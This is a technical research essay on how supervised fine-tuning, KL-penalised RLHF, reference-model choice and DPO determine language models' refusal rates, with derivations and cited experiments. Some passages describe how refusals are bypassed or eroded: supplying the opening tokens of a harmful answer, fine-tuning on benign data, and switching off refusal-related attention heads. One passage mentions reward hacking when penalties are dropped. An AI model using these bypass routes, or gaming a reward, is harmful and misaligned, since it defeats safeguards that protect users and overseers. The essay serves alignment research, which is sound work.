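However, ordinary SFT doesn't do that calculation. Suppose our belief about a model's refusal rate is a Beta(1, 999) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1%. After 100 observed refusals, Bayes' rule raises the mean to 101/1,100, or about 9%. Enough SFT on the same 100 refusals would push the rate towards 100%, because each pass through the data counts them again. Bianchi and colleagues trained for up to four passes. Starting from pretrained weights and stopping early acts somewhat like a prior, but the developers' training settings determine its strength.

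SFT also differs from conditioning on a prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* gives the example of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it learns to continue the counting pattern.

After SFT, we can calculate a reward that would reweight the old responses to match the new model, although nobody chose that reward beforehand. It is β times the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one. At β = 0.1, examples that raise the refusal rate from 0.001 to 0.9 have the same effect as a reward gap of 0.91 between refusals and other responses. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) similarly shows that a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward for each token. But a reward calculated from the finished model only redescribes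 what SFT did. Developers couldn't have used it to predict how many examples they needed, or that refusals would spread to a question about hurricanes.

### Must SFT install refusals?

The evidence is against the claim that supervised fine-tuning installs refusal, if "install" means giving a model a response it otherwise couldn't produce. Many base models refuse before any safety training, and the RLHF comparison model in Constitutional AI learned to refuse without a supervised stage, as did AlphaAlign-Zero. An and colleagues also put four example responses, one of them a refusal, into a base model's prompt without changing its weights. The model's safety scores were similar whether or not the prompt also included the requests those responses answered.

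Safety training changes a model's weights, and copying the changed weights into another model can make it refuse too. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) selected 90 harmful prompts that a safety-trained model refused and its counterpart without safety training answered. Copying the trained model's feed-forward weights into the counterpart restored 63 of the refusals, while copying its attention weights restored only 17. This shows where the change lies, but it doesn't show that SFT was necessary, because reward training also changes weights.

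A weaker claim, that reward training needs help when refusals are too rare to sample, is more plausible. SFT on written refusals quickly raises their probability, but a prompt used during sampling can do the same, and context distillation can make the prompt's effect last.

Demonstrations are harder to replace when developers want a particular kind of refusal. A base model may often write "I can't help with that", but it is much less likely to apply a company's unpublished policy, choose between partial help and refusal, and offer suitable alternatives. Even if its prior probability of refusing is 0.3, its prior probability of a response that does all three could be tiny.

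## How the choice of reference model changes the result

Suppose a base model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.0001, and SFT on refusals raises this to 0.6. Developers then train the fine-tuned model with a reward gap of 0.3 in favour of refusals and β = 0.1. By the log-odds formula, the target distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of refusal by e³, or about 20. The target probability of refusal is therefore about 97% if the reference is the fine-tuned model, but 0.2% if it is the base model.

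Both runs start from the same SFT model and use the same reward. In the first, that model is also the reference, so the KL penalty starts at zero and the reward raises the refusal rate. In the second, the reference is the base model. A refusal rate of 60% earns 0.18 more reward than never refusing, but incurs a KL penalty of 0.49 because it is so far from the base model's rate. The best policy therefore loses nearly all the refusals that SFT taught, even though refusing earns more reward.

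### The initial policy affects only the route

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) confirms by derivation that the target does not depend on the initial policy, so with perfect optimisation all starting points lead to the same distribution. Practical training can stop far short of that distribution, so the starting point matters too. Suppose developers make the fine-tuned model the reference but start from the base model. The target is again 97% refusal, but the model still samples a refusal only once in 10,000 responses, so training has few refusals to reinforce despite the good reference.

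An experiment on mathematics comes close to the opposite arrangement, with a trained model as the initial policy and the base model as the reference. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning until its validation score peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with a KL penalty. With the base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly, so they used the peak checkpoint instead. They report this only in a footnote, but it is what we would expect if the penalty was undoing the earlier training.

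Even with the peak checkpoint as reference, validation scores fell after a brief improvement when β was at or below 0.1. With β = 1, they stayed stable but stopped improving.

### Four possible references

The table compares four reference models under the same reward and β. The rates for the helpful-only and aligned models are illustrative. A negative gap means the reward favours compliance.

| Reference model | Refusal prior | Refusals in target | Reward gap needed for 97% refusal |
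|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1.26 |
| SFT with refusals | 0.6 | 97% | 0.30 |
| Helpful-only SFT | 0.00001 | 0.02% | 1.49 |
| Already aligned | 0.99 | 99.95% | −0.12 |

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) confirms that developers usually use the SFT model, rather than the base model, as the reference. If the base model is the reference, the reward has to offset the KL penalty for the whole change from the base model's refusal rate, including any part that SFT has already made.

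With the second reference, SFT on refusals, the penalty only weakly protects refusals. A model that never refused would diverge from this reference by ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, for a penalty of only 0.09 units of reward at β = 0.1. The penalty for always refusing is ten times as large when the base model is the reference. If the reward model scored compliance 0.3 higher than refusal, the target under the SFT reference would refuse only 7% of the time.

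Helpful-only SFT trains a model on ordinary requests and helpful answers, with no refusals. The resulting model may refuse less than the base model did, as the comparison between Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA 7B and the base models in the 2024 test suggested. It could therefore be a worse reference than the base model.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies a similar loss of behaviours. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and it tends to preserve common behaviours but drop rare ones. Cha and Cho argue that the lost behaviours are then hard to recover through preference training, because the distilled model seldom samples them and the penalty discourages them when they do appear. In their experiments with the SmolLM2 family, training on preferences before distillation produced higher rewards than distilling first.

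Cha and Cho base the second trap on the penalty for a response growing without limit as its reference probability approaches zero, but this growth is only logarithmic. Switching from the base reference to the helpful-only one makes refusals ten times rarer but adds only 0.23 to the penalty for always refusing. Sampling is the more serious problem if the helpful-only model is also the initial policy, because a refusal then takes ten times as many samples to find.

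An already aligned model is the natural reference when developers want to teach something else without losing refusals. With this reference, the target in the table would still refuse 97% of the time if the reward slightly favoured compliance. The penalty also preserves the aligned model's mistakes, including refusals of harmless requests.

*Two to Tango* (2026), which describes a way to choose fine-tuning data that won't erode safety, uses an aligned starting model in a related way. One variant measures how far the model in training has moved from the starting model on safety-sensitive prompts, so it needs no written safe responses. It uses the same direction of KL divergence as SFT, so the penalty for losing refusals has no upper limit. With the usual KL penalty and a reference model that refuses 99% of the time, the penalty for losing refusals is at most 4.6 nats.

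A strong KL penalty can reduce misalignment but interfere with the new task. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a Qwen model gave misaligned responses 29.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. A strong KL penalty reduced this to 3.6%, but accuracy on the task fell from 99.9% to 87.6%.

### Combining references

Developers can also penalise distance from several models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that if the penalties have weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to one, the optimum is

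$$\pi^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\beta}\prod_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

With several reference models, the prior is a weighted geometric mean of the references. If they differ only in their total probability of refusal, the prior log-odds of refusal are the weighted average of their log-odds. Equal weights on the base and SFT models give a combined refusal prior of about 1.2% and a target that refuses about 20% of the time. The SFT model would need about 65% of the weight for the target to refuse half the time.

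Earlier researchers had approximated this optimum with a weighted harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest probability. In the same example, this approximation gives a refusal rate of only 0.7%. Both formulas give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under even one reference model.

### Whose prior is it?

When the reference is a base model, "prior" has roughly its usual meaning, because it describes the model's output distribution before developers trained it to behave in a particular way. If the reference has been through SFT, the prior also reflects the developers' decisions about which requests to refuse and how.

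In the running example, the log-odds of refusal are −9.2 in the base model, 0.4 after SFT and 3.4 in the target, so those decisions, made during SFT, account for 9.6 of the 12.6 units of change, or about three-quarters. The Bayesian reading explains why the refusal rate should rise from 60% after SFT to 97% in the target, but it takes the 60% as given, and with it most of the change from the base model.

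If a different base model had refused this request with probability 0.48, SFT would have added only 0.5 units and the reward would have added 3. The Bayesian calculation would then explain most of the change, starting from a prior that the developers hadn't written. So we can't tell how much the Bayesian reading explains without measuring the base model's refusal rate.

Ordinary SFT does not perform a Bayesian update, so SFT followed by RLHF is not a single Bayesian inference from the base model. Developers might describe it as one by analogy with the routine Bayesian practice of using the posterior from one set of data as the prior for the next.

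### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers replace the reference with the current model every so often and continue training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, whose work on coverage collapse showed how a fixed reference can let good responses become rare, analyse these reference resets as a series of rounds. If each round reaches its target exactly, the first produces

$$\pi_1(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

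The second round uses π₁ as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again. After K rounds,

$$\pi_K(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta},\qquad \ln\frac{p_K}{1-p_K}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{K(r_R-r_C)}{\beta}.$$

With the base model as the first reference, each round adds 3 to the log-odds of refusal. The reward's contribution grows with each round, while the original prior's stays the same.

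| Exact rounds | Refusal rate | Groups of 16 samples with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 47% |
| 3 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 94% | almost 100% |

A penalty that would have held refusals at 0.2% with a fixed reference therefore allows 94% after four rounds. Each round also makes refusals easier to sample in the next. But in the first round, the model still has to learn from refusals that appear once in 10,000 samples, and resetting the reference doesn't make those more common.

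Resetting the reference between rounds can change the result in practice, even though K exact rounds have the same optimum as a single round with the original reference and β divided by K. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its target, the model keeps producing the best responses at least half as often as the base model on most prompts. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps its target nearby and makes it easier to reach. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved RLHF on a summarisation task. They attribute this to resets leading the model to regions where small changes have less effect and the reward model is more accurate.

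Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite ProRL, DeepSeek's training procedures, and the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models as examples of resetting the reference model during training. ProRL's developers introduced resets because the penalty from a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

Resets also weaken any protection the original reference gave. Suppose the SFT model refuses 60% of the time and the reward slightly favours compliance, by 0.1. With a fixed reference, the target policy refuses 36% of the time. If the reference is instead reset after each round, and each round reaches its target exactly, the refusal rate falls to 2.7% after four rounds.

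### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes drop the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this "common practice" and reports that it allowed less restricted updates without destabilising training or causing over-optimisation. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, also has no penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, left it out because a second model would not fit in the memory of its two GPUs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) left it out because it did not improve performance.

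Other developers keep a small penalty. Huang, Wu and colleagues report a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value in training with automatically checkable rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used no penalty for two coding tasks but set β to 0.001 for story writing, because Llama models were unstable without a penalty.

These examples show that penalty-free training is common in 2025 and 2026, but they come mostly from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Ackermann and colleagues also associate the trend with rule-based rewards, and warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or another language model scores the responses. Developers usually use such model-based scoring to train refusals.

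*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO's error rose during training when the penalty was removed, in small models trained from scratch with reward only at the end of each attempt. The penalty measured distance from the model that had just generated the samples, not from a fixed starting model, so it stabilised the updates without preserving any original prior.

For refusals, a tiny β has almost the same effect on the target as no penalty. In the running example, a base reference gives a refusal rate of 15% at β = 0.04. At β = 0.001, the reward outweighs all four priors, so the choice of reference hardly changes the target.

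Without a KL penalty, the initial policy plays much of the prior's role in practice. If refusals earn 0.3 more reward than all other responses, the optimal policy always refuses, whatever the starting point. But by the exact-gradient calculation used earlier, the SFT model reaches 97% refusal in about 120 steps, while the base model needs about 33,500. A developer who stopped both runs after 1,000 steps would see a large difference in refusal rates, even though both runs have the same optimum.

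The penalty also preserves some refusals when the reward slightly favours compliance. If the reward favours compliance by 0.05, the target with the SFT reference and β = 0.1 still refuses 48% of the time, whereas the optimum without a penalty never refuses.

### What DPO does with its reference

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, with no separate reward model. It rearranges the target formula so that the reward for a response is β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference, plus a constant. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Let Δ_θ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the trained model, and Δ_ref the same difference under the reference. The loss for one pair is

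$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the running example, we can treat all refusals as one response and everything else as another. A reward gap of 0.3 means that annotators prefer the refusal 57% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when Δ_θ = Δ_ref + 3, which is the same log-odds formula. DPO therefore has the same targets as before, 97% refusal with the SFT reference and 0.2% with the base reference.

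Real pairs contain particular texts, and a text's probability depends on its length. Even when the refusal prior is tiny, a ten-word refusal can be more probable than any specific 500-word answer, so Δ_ref for a pair can be positive.

DPO has an advantage for rare refusals because developers can supply them instead of waiting for the model to sample one. The strength of the update on a pair is proportional to σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). When the trained model starts as a copy of the reference, this factor is one half however improbable the refusal is. Cha and Cho argue that the update nearly vanishes for a response that is very rare under the reference, but their calculation assumes that the trained model already gives the two responses about equal probability, which is not normally true at the start of training.

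The problem that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* does arise later in training. If Δ_ref is −3 and training has raised Δ_θ to −1, the model still gives the rejected response almost three times the probability of the preferred one. But with β = 1, the factor has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.119 because the model has improved relative to the reference. In the running example with a base reference, the factor at even odds would be 0.28 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0001 at β = 1.

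If annotators always prefer the refusal, the loss has no minimum at any finite Δ_θ, and endless training would overcome any prior that gives refusal a nonzero probability. In that case, the reference model affects how quickly refusals become common and how common they are after a training run of normal length.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, show how strongly the reference model can still influence the trained model. They trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on preference pairs, using the same model before this training as the reference. At β = 0.1, the implied reward ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly, but the trained model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs. At β = 0.01, the second figure rose to 60.5%.

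Lowering β in DPO, which loosens the constraint keeping the model close to the reference, improved general instruction-following only up to a point. On AlpacaEval 2, where a higher score is better, the Mistral model scored 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 after DPO at β = 0.1, 16.25 at β = 0.01 and 12.36 at β = 0.005. A Tulu 2 model did best at β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005.

Liu and colleagues then kept the initial policy fixed and changed the reference. These are the best scores across different values of β.

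| Initial policy | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was the strongest of these models on its own, but it was not the best reference for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only when it resembles the model being trained, since Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. The formula for the target contains no such condition, so the results are more evidence that training in practice depends on both the reference and the model being trained. The test did not measure refusals, so it does not show how a stronger reference would affect them.

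Better references do not remove premature satisfaction either. Yuan, Yu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on a standard preference dataset and found that even the version already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. In the running example, that would raise the target with a base reference from 0.2% to 95%. But because HyPO ignores the prior wherever it favours the response the annotators rejected, the result is no longer a Bayesian update of that prior.

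### When DPO makes refusals rarer

DPO can also lower the refusal rate when every label favours refusing. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to raise the refusal rate of two models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from each model. They labelled refusals as preferred over other responses, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were the same type.

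After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. These runs used an aligned model as both the reference and the initial policy, and neither use prevented the drop in refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals. On these prompts, DPO trains the model to prefer one refusal to the other, and its loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives the preferred refusal, A, probability 0.5, the other refusal, B, 0.3 and compliance 0.2, and training changes these to 0.15, 0.01 and 0.84. The loss falls because A is now 15 times as likely as B, up from 1.7 times, even though the probability of compliance has risen from 20% to 84%.

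Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes less likely even as its lead over the rejected one grows. They show that the effect is worst when the model represents the two responses similarly. In a simpler experiment, training models to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

Comparing refusals only with each other doesn't measure how good compliance is, so very different distributions can fit these comparisons equally well. DPO is equivalent to the KL-penalised target only if the comparisons also link refusals to the other responses. On-policy reward training has a safeguard because once the model starts to comply, it samples compliant answers, which the reward can then penalise.

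Razin and colleagues found three changes that each prevented the drop in refusals: adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, training on human-labelled responses from a range of other models, and keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses the model represented most differently. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The filter was most likely to keep pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, and a model that almost never or almost always refuses will seldom produce such a pair by itself.

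## Predictions about the wording and depth of trained refusals

The log-odds formula uses the target distribution only to calculate how often a model should refuse. But the target assigns a probability to every response, so it also predicts which words refusals contain, where in a response training changes the model most, and whether later training can undo the change.

### Wording inherited from SFT

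The target preserves the probability ratio between equally rewarded responses, so it also predicts how refusals are worded. Suppose the reference is an SFT model that begins 60% of its refusals with "I cannot", 30% with "I apologize" and 10% in other ways. If every refusal scores the same, the target keeps these shares at any β, even if the total probability of refusal rises from 0.1 to 0.99. The wording should then come from SFT, and reward training should change only how often the model refuses.

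The prediction depends on different refusal wordings receiving nearly equal rewards. If the reward model scores "I apologize" 0.1 higher than "I cannot", the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. Each wording's share of refusals should change least when a fixed rule, such as AlphaAlign's list of stock phrases, gives every refusal the same reward.

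Released chat models begin their refusals with very few different phrases. On 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and that Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. We would expect this if the two developers' example responses favoured different phrases. But we would see the same result if the reward model happened to score one phrase higher, or if training eliminated the others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could count the openings in the SFT model's refusals and count them again after reward training.

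Wording can also be narrow when training reaches its target, because the target itself may put most of its probability on a few responses. GX-Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse too. With equal rewards, it happens whenever those responses were already much more probable than others under the reference model.

### Collapse onto a few valid answers

Training can also narrow the wording when the target distribution does not. Dymetman shows how this happens using a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and receives a reward of 1 if the first and last digits match. They match about 35% of the time in the starting model. As β shrinks, the target approaches the "filtered" distribution, which is the starting model conditioned on success. This distribution keeps all nine valid sequences in their original relative proportions.

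The model being trained, however, chooses each digit based only on the previous one. It cannot represent the filtered distribution because its choice of the last digit cannot depend directly on the first. It can still produce valid sequences by repeating one digit. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output is 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% is 000 alone. The filtered distribution would give about 49% to the six valid sequences that mix digits, which the model now rarely produces.

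Dymetman points out that the same restricted family contains models much closer to the filtered distribution. But the closest one, by the SFT direction of KL divergence, produces valid sequences only 39% of the time. If a valid sequence were one that refused a dangerous request, most developers would choose the collapsed model instead.

A real language model can condition each word on all the preceding text, and the first few words usually determine whether a response is a refusal, so this limitation should matter less for refusals. But collapse also occurred when Dymetman used a model that could represent the filtered distribution. At small β, the steep early gradient pushed the model towards a single sequence. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse.

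*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for how two equally rewarded responses drift apart. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, and a is a response's reward minus the current average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

When two responses earn the same above-average reward, training raises the probability of the likelier one by a larger factor. Suppose refusal A starts at 0.2, refusal B at 0.1 and compliance at 0.7, with a reward of 1 for either refusal and 0 for compliance. By the time the model refuses 99% of the time, A is about 14 times as likely as B, and at 99.9% it is about 43 times as likely. With a KL penalty, A is only twice as likely as B at the optimum, so the penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but training may stop before then.

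Experiments on reasoning tasks show similar narrowing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe trained models that succeed more often on a single attempt but less often when allowed many. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports that GRPO concentrates on one solution once it has found it. When Huang, Wu and colleagues raised β, the divergence that the penalty measures shrank quickly, but the divergence in the other direction, which grows when a model drops responses that the reference model gives, shrank much more slowly. None of this work measured refusals, but it makes it doubtful that trained refusals inherit the reference model's wording exactly when β is small.

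### Why the opening words should change most

A language model writes one token at a time, so we can split its divergence from the reference model into a sum over positions. This is the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

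Here y_<t is the text before position t. If a reference model refuses once in a thousand samples, conditioning it on refusing produces a total divergence of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. After an opening that the reference model would continue into a refusal with probability q, the divergence over the rest of the response is ln(1/q). For q = 0.98 this is 0.02 nats, so 99.7% of the divergence falls within the opening.

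The prediction therefore depends on whether base models finish the refusals they start. Qi and colleagues made two base models begin with a refusal, using "I apologize, but I cannot" and shorter openings.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
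| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

If we generously count every harmless continuation as a refusal, the remaining surprisal of a refusal by Llama is about 0.16 nats after "I apologize". It falls to 0.02 nats after "I apologize, but I cannot", so the first five words almost completely determine that the response will be a refusal.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how confidently base models continue a given response, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the response's next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful answers. This suggests that a base model tends to continue whichever kind of response it has begun.

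### What happens after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models at each token position. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later, which they describe as using most of a KL "budget" on the opening. They measured this along harmful answers, whereas the chain rule averages over responses that the trained model writes. A model that nearly always refuses almost never writes the openings they tested, so their result doesn't directly confirm the chain-rule argument.

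The log-odds formula applies to any partial response, so it predicts a large change in behaviour after a harmful opening, provided that the reward treats turning back as a refusal. If the reference model turns back from a harmful opening 1% of the time, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 raises this to 99.6%. But Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answers almost no direct harmful requests, completed 42% of harmful answers when researchers supplied the first five tokens and 57% when they supplied 40. We don't know that model's reward gap or β, but such a shallow change suggests that training fell short of its target on text the model rarely wrote.

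Qi and colleagues offer much the same explanation. People who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening for the reward to penalise. To supply such examples, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary requests and on 256 harmful ones in which the refusal often began after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model then completed it only 2.8% of the time, and when given 40, 4.5% of the time. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

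Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that better data or optimisation could not make alignment deeper under the standard objective. Young proves that the training signal at each position depends on how much the token chosen there changes the expected harm of the full response. Once the opening has fixed how harmful the response will be, later positions receive no signal, so on this account the optimal change is shallow.

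The theorem is sound, but it applies only when a response's opening already determines how harmful the response is. If the model can still switch to a refusal after that opening, the later tokens do receive a signal. The signal is tiny when the model rarely reaches such openings, so learning is slow but not impossible. Young proposes adding a reward for words such as "Sorry" after harmful openings supplied during training. The optimum for that reward adds a constant to the log-odds of switching to a refusal, as in the earlier log-odds formula.

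### Gradients, data and the place of the decision

Lyu and colleagues explain the concentration by the speed of learning. During SFT, a token that the model already predicts with high confidence produces little gradient, so the later words of a refusal hardly change the weights. Their proof assumes that confidence approaches certainty, but the measured probabilities were nearer to 0.5, and at that level their bound doesn't guarantee a small gradient. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, because many wordings are acceptable. This explanation and the chain-rule argument both depend on base models finishing the refusals they start, so evidence that they do doesn't favour either.

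*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a more general explanation: early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction. Training should then change the start of a response regardless of its content. *ShallowDefend* (2026) is a useful test because its model assesses the request before writing an explicit decision token. The divergence spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. The change therefore depended on where the model made its decision rather than on position in the response, as the chain rule would suggest.

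The training data can also place the decision early in the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the responses in preference datasets and trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. They found that the signal distinguishing preferred responses often lies in the early tokens.

Other training methods change the output deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Training in stages raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts. The chain rule allows for this, because if training teaches a kind of reasoning that the base model wouldn't continue by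 itself, the later tokens have to change as well.

In models that reason before answering, refusal may fail long after the first few tokens of output. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Switching off 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they suppressed refusal, brought the success rate of attacks below 10%. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. In the poorly aligned models, a comparison limited to the first few tokens would miss the drop.

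### Can later training undo it?

The target distribution makes compliance rare but not impossible. If refusal training adds 10 to the log-odds of refusal, then later training or a change of context that subtracts 10 should restore the original rate of compliance.

Refusals weaken easily, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training instead on database queries raised it to 15.4%, and on mathematics problems to 3.3%. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and did not exceed 2.9% after training on any of the same three datasets. Measured in log-odds, training on the summaries moved Llama about three-fifths of the way back to its base model, although this figure is rough because the rates are averaged over prompts.

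The log-odds formula doesn't predict this, although the result looks like a success for the Bayesian account. A dataset of summaries contains no reward for or against refusing a dangerous request, so the formula implies that the refusal rate on such requests should stay the same. The rate changes because the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

The location of the weakening does fit the chain-rule argument. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original chat model, training on summaries raised the rate of harmful answers only to 3.2%. The model still learned to summarise almost as well, scoring 50.1 with the penalty and 51.7 without it.

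Other accounts also predict that refusals will weaken. On a gradient account, updates for the new task disturb the directions in weight space that safety depends on. On an "elasticity" account, fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained distribution. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe responses of varying diversity, from a single fixed template to many styles, and then fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. Models trained on less diverse responses lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate, which is hard to explain by the refusal rate alone. If the same holds for reward training, a model that collapses onto one stock refusal will also lose that refusal more easily.

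In another experiment, Huang, Chen and Dong trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the safety rate was back near its original level, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. The log-odds formula gives models with the same refusal rate and reward the same target, regardless of their earlier training. Models with the same average refusal rate could still differ on individual prompts, and the researchers describe their results as consistent with their theory, not as a direct measurement of the forces it proposes. But the results show that a model's refusal rate can return to its old value while the model still differs from the original.

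The change can also be reversed. Huang, Chen and Dong fine-tuned models to misbehave, then removed most of the misbehaviour with a few steps of training on harmless data. Context may help to restore refusals as well. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. A simple classifier could distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones much more clearly using the activations at those tokens than using those at the last word written, and the distinction became clearer as the response grew longer. So a model's activations can still indicate that an answer is harmful while the model is writing it, although detecting this with a classifier does not make the model refuse.

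A better test of the Bayesian account would be to vary the order of training. Under that account, two updates with fixed rewards multiply the prior by exp(r₁/β) and exp(r₂/β), so their order makes no difference. Researchers could train one model to refuse and then to summarise, train another in the reverse order, and compare their refusal rates. If the later training always had the greater effect, ordinary forgetting would be a better description than Bayesian updating.

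### Reward and the square root of KL

In Anthropic's 2022 experiments on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the average reward rose approximately linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model throughout RLHF. Korbak and colleagues admit they cannot explain this relation.

The target formula gets part of the way to an explanation. Dymetman notes that as 1/β increases, the target's average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. Let V be that variance under the reference model. While 1/β is small, the average reward rises by about V/β and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

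$$\text{gain in average reward}\approx\sqrt{2V\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

This is a straight line when plotted against the square root of KL, and it is exact at any distance if the reward is normally distributed under the reference model.

The approximation fails badly for a rare refusal with a reward of 0 or 1. If the prior probability of refusal is 0.001, the reward variance V is also about 0.001, and the approximation predicts that making refusal certain requires a KL divergence of about 500 nats. The true value is 6.9 nats. An average over many prompts with graded rewards could still look straight, so the observed line tells us little about how training changes any one refusal.

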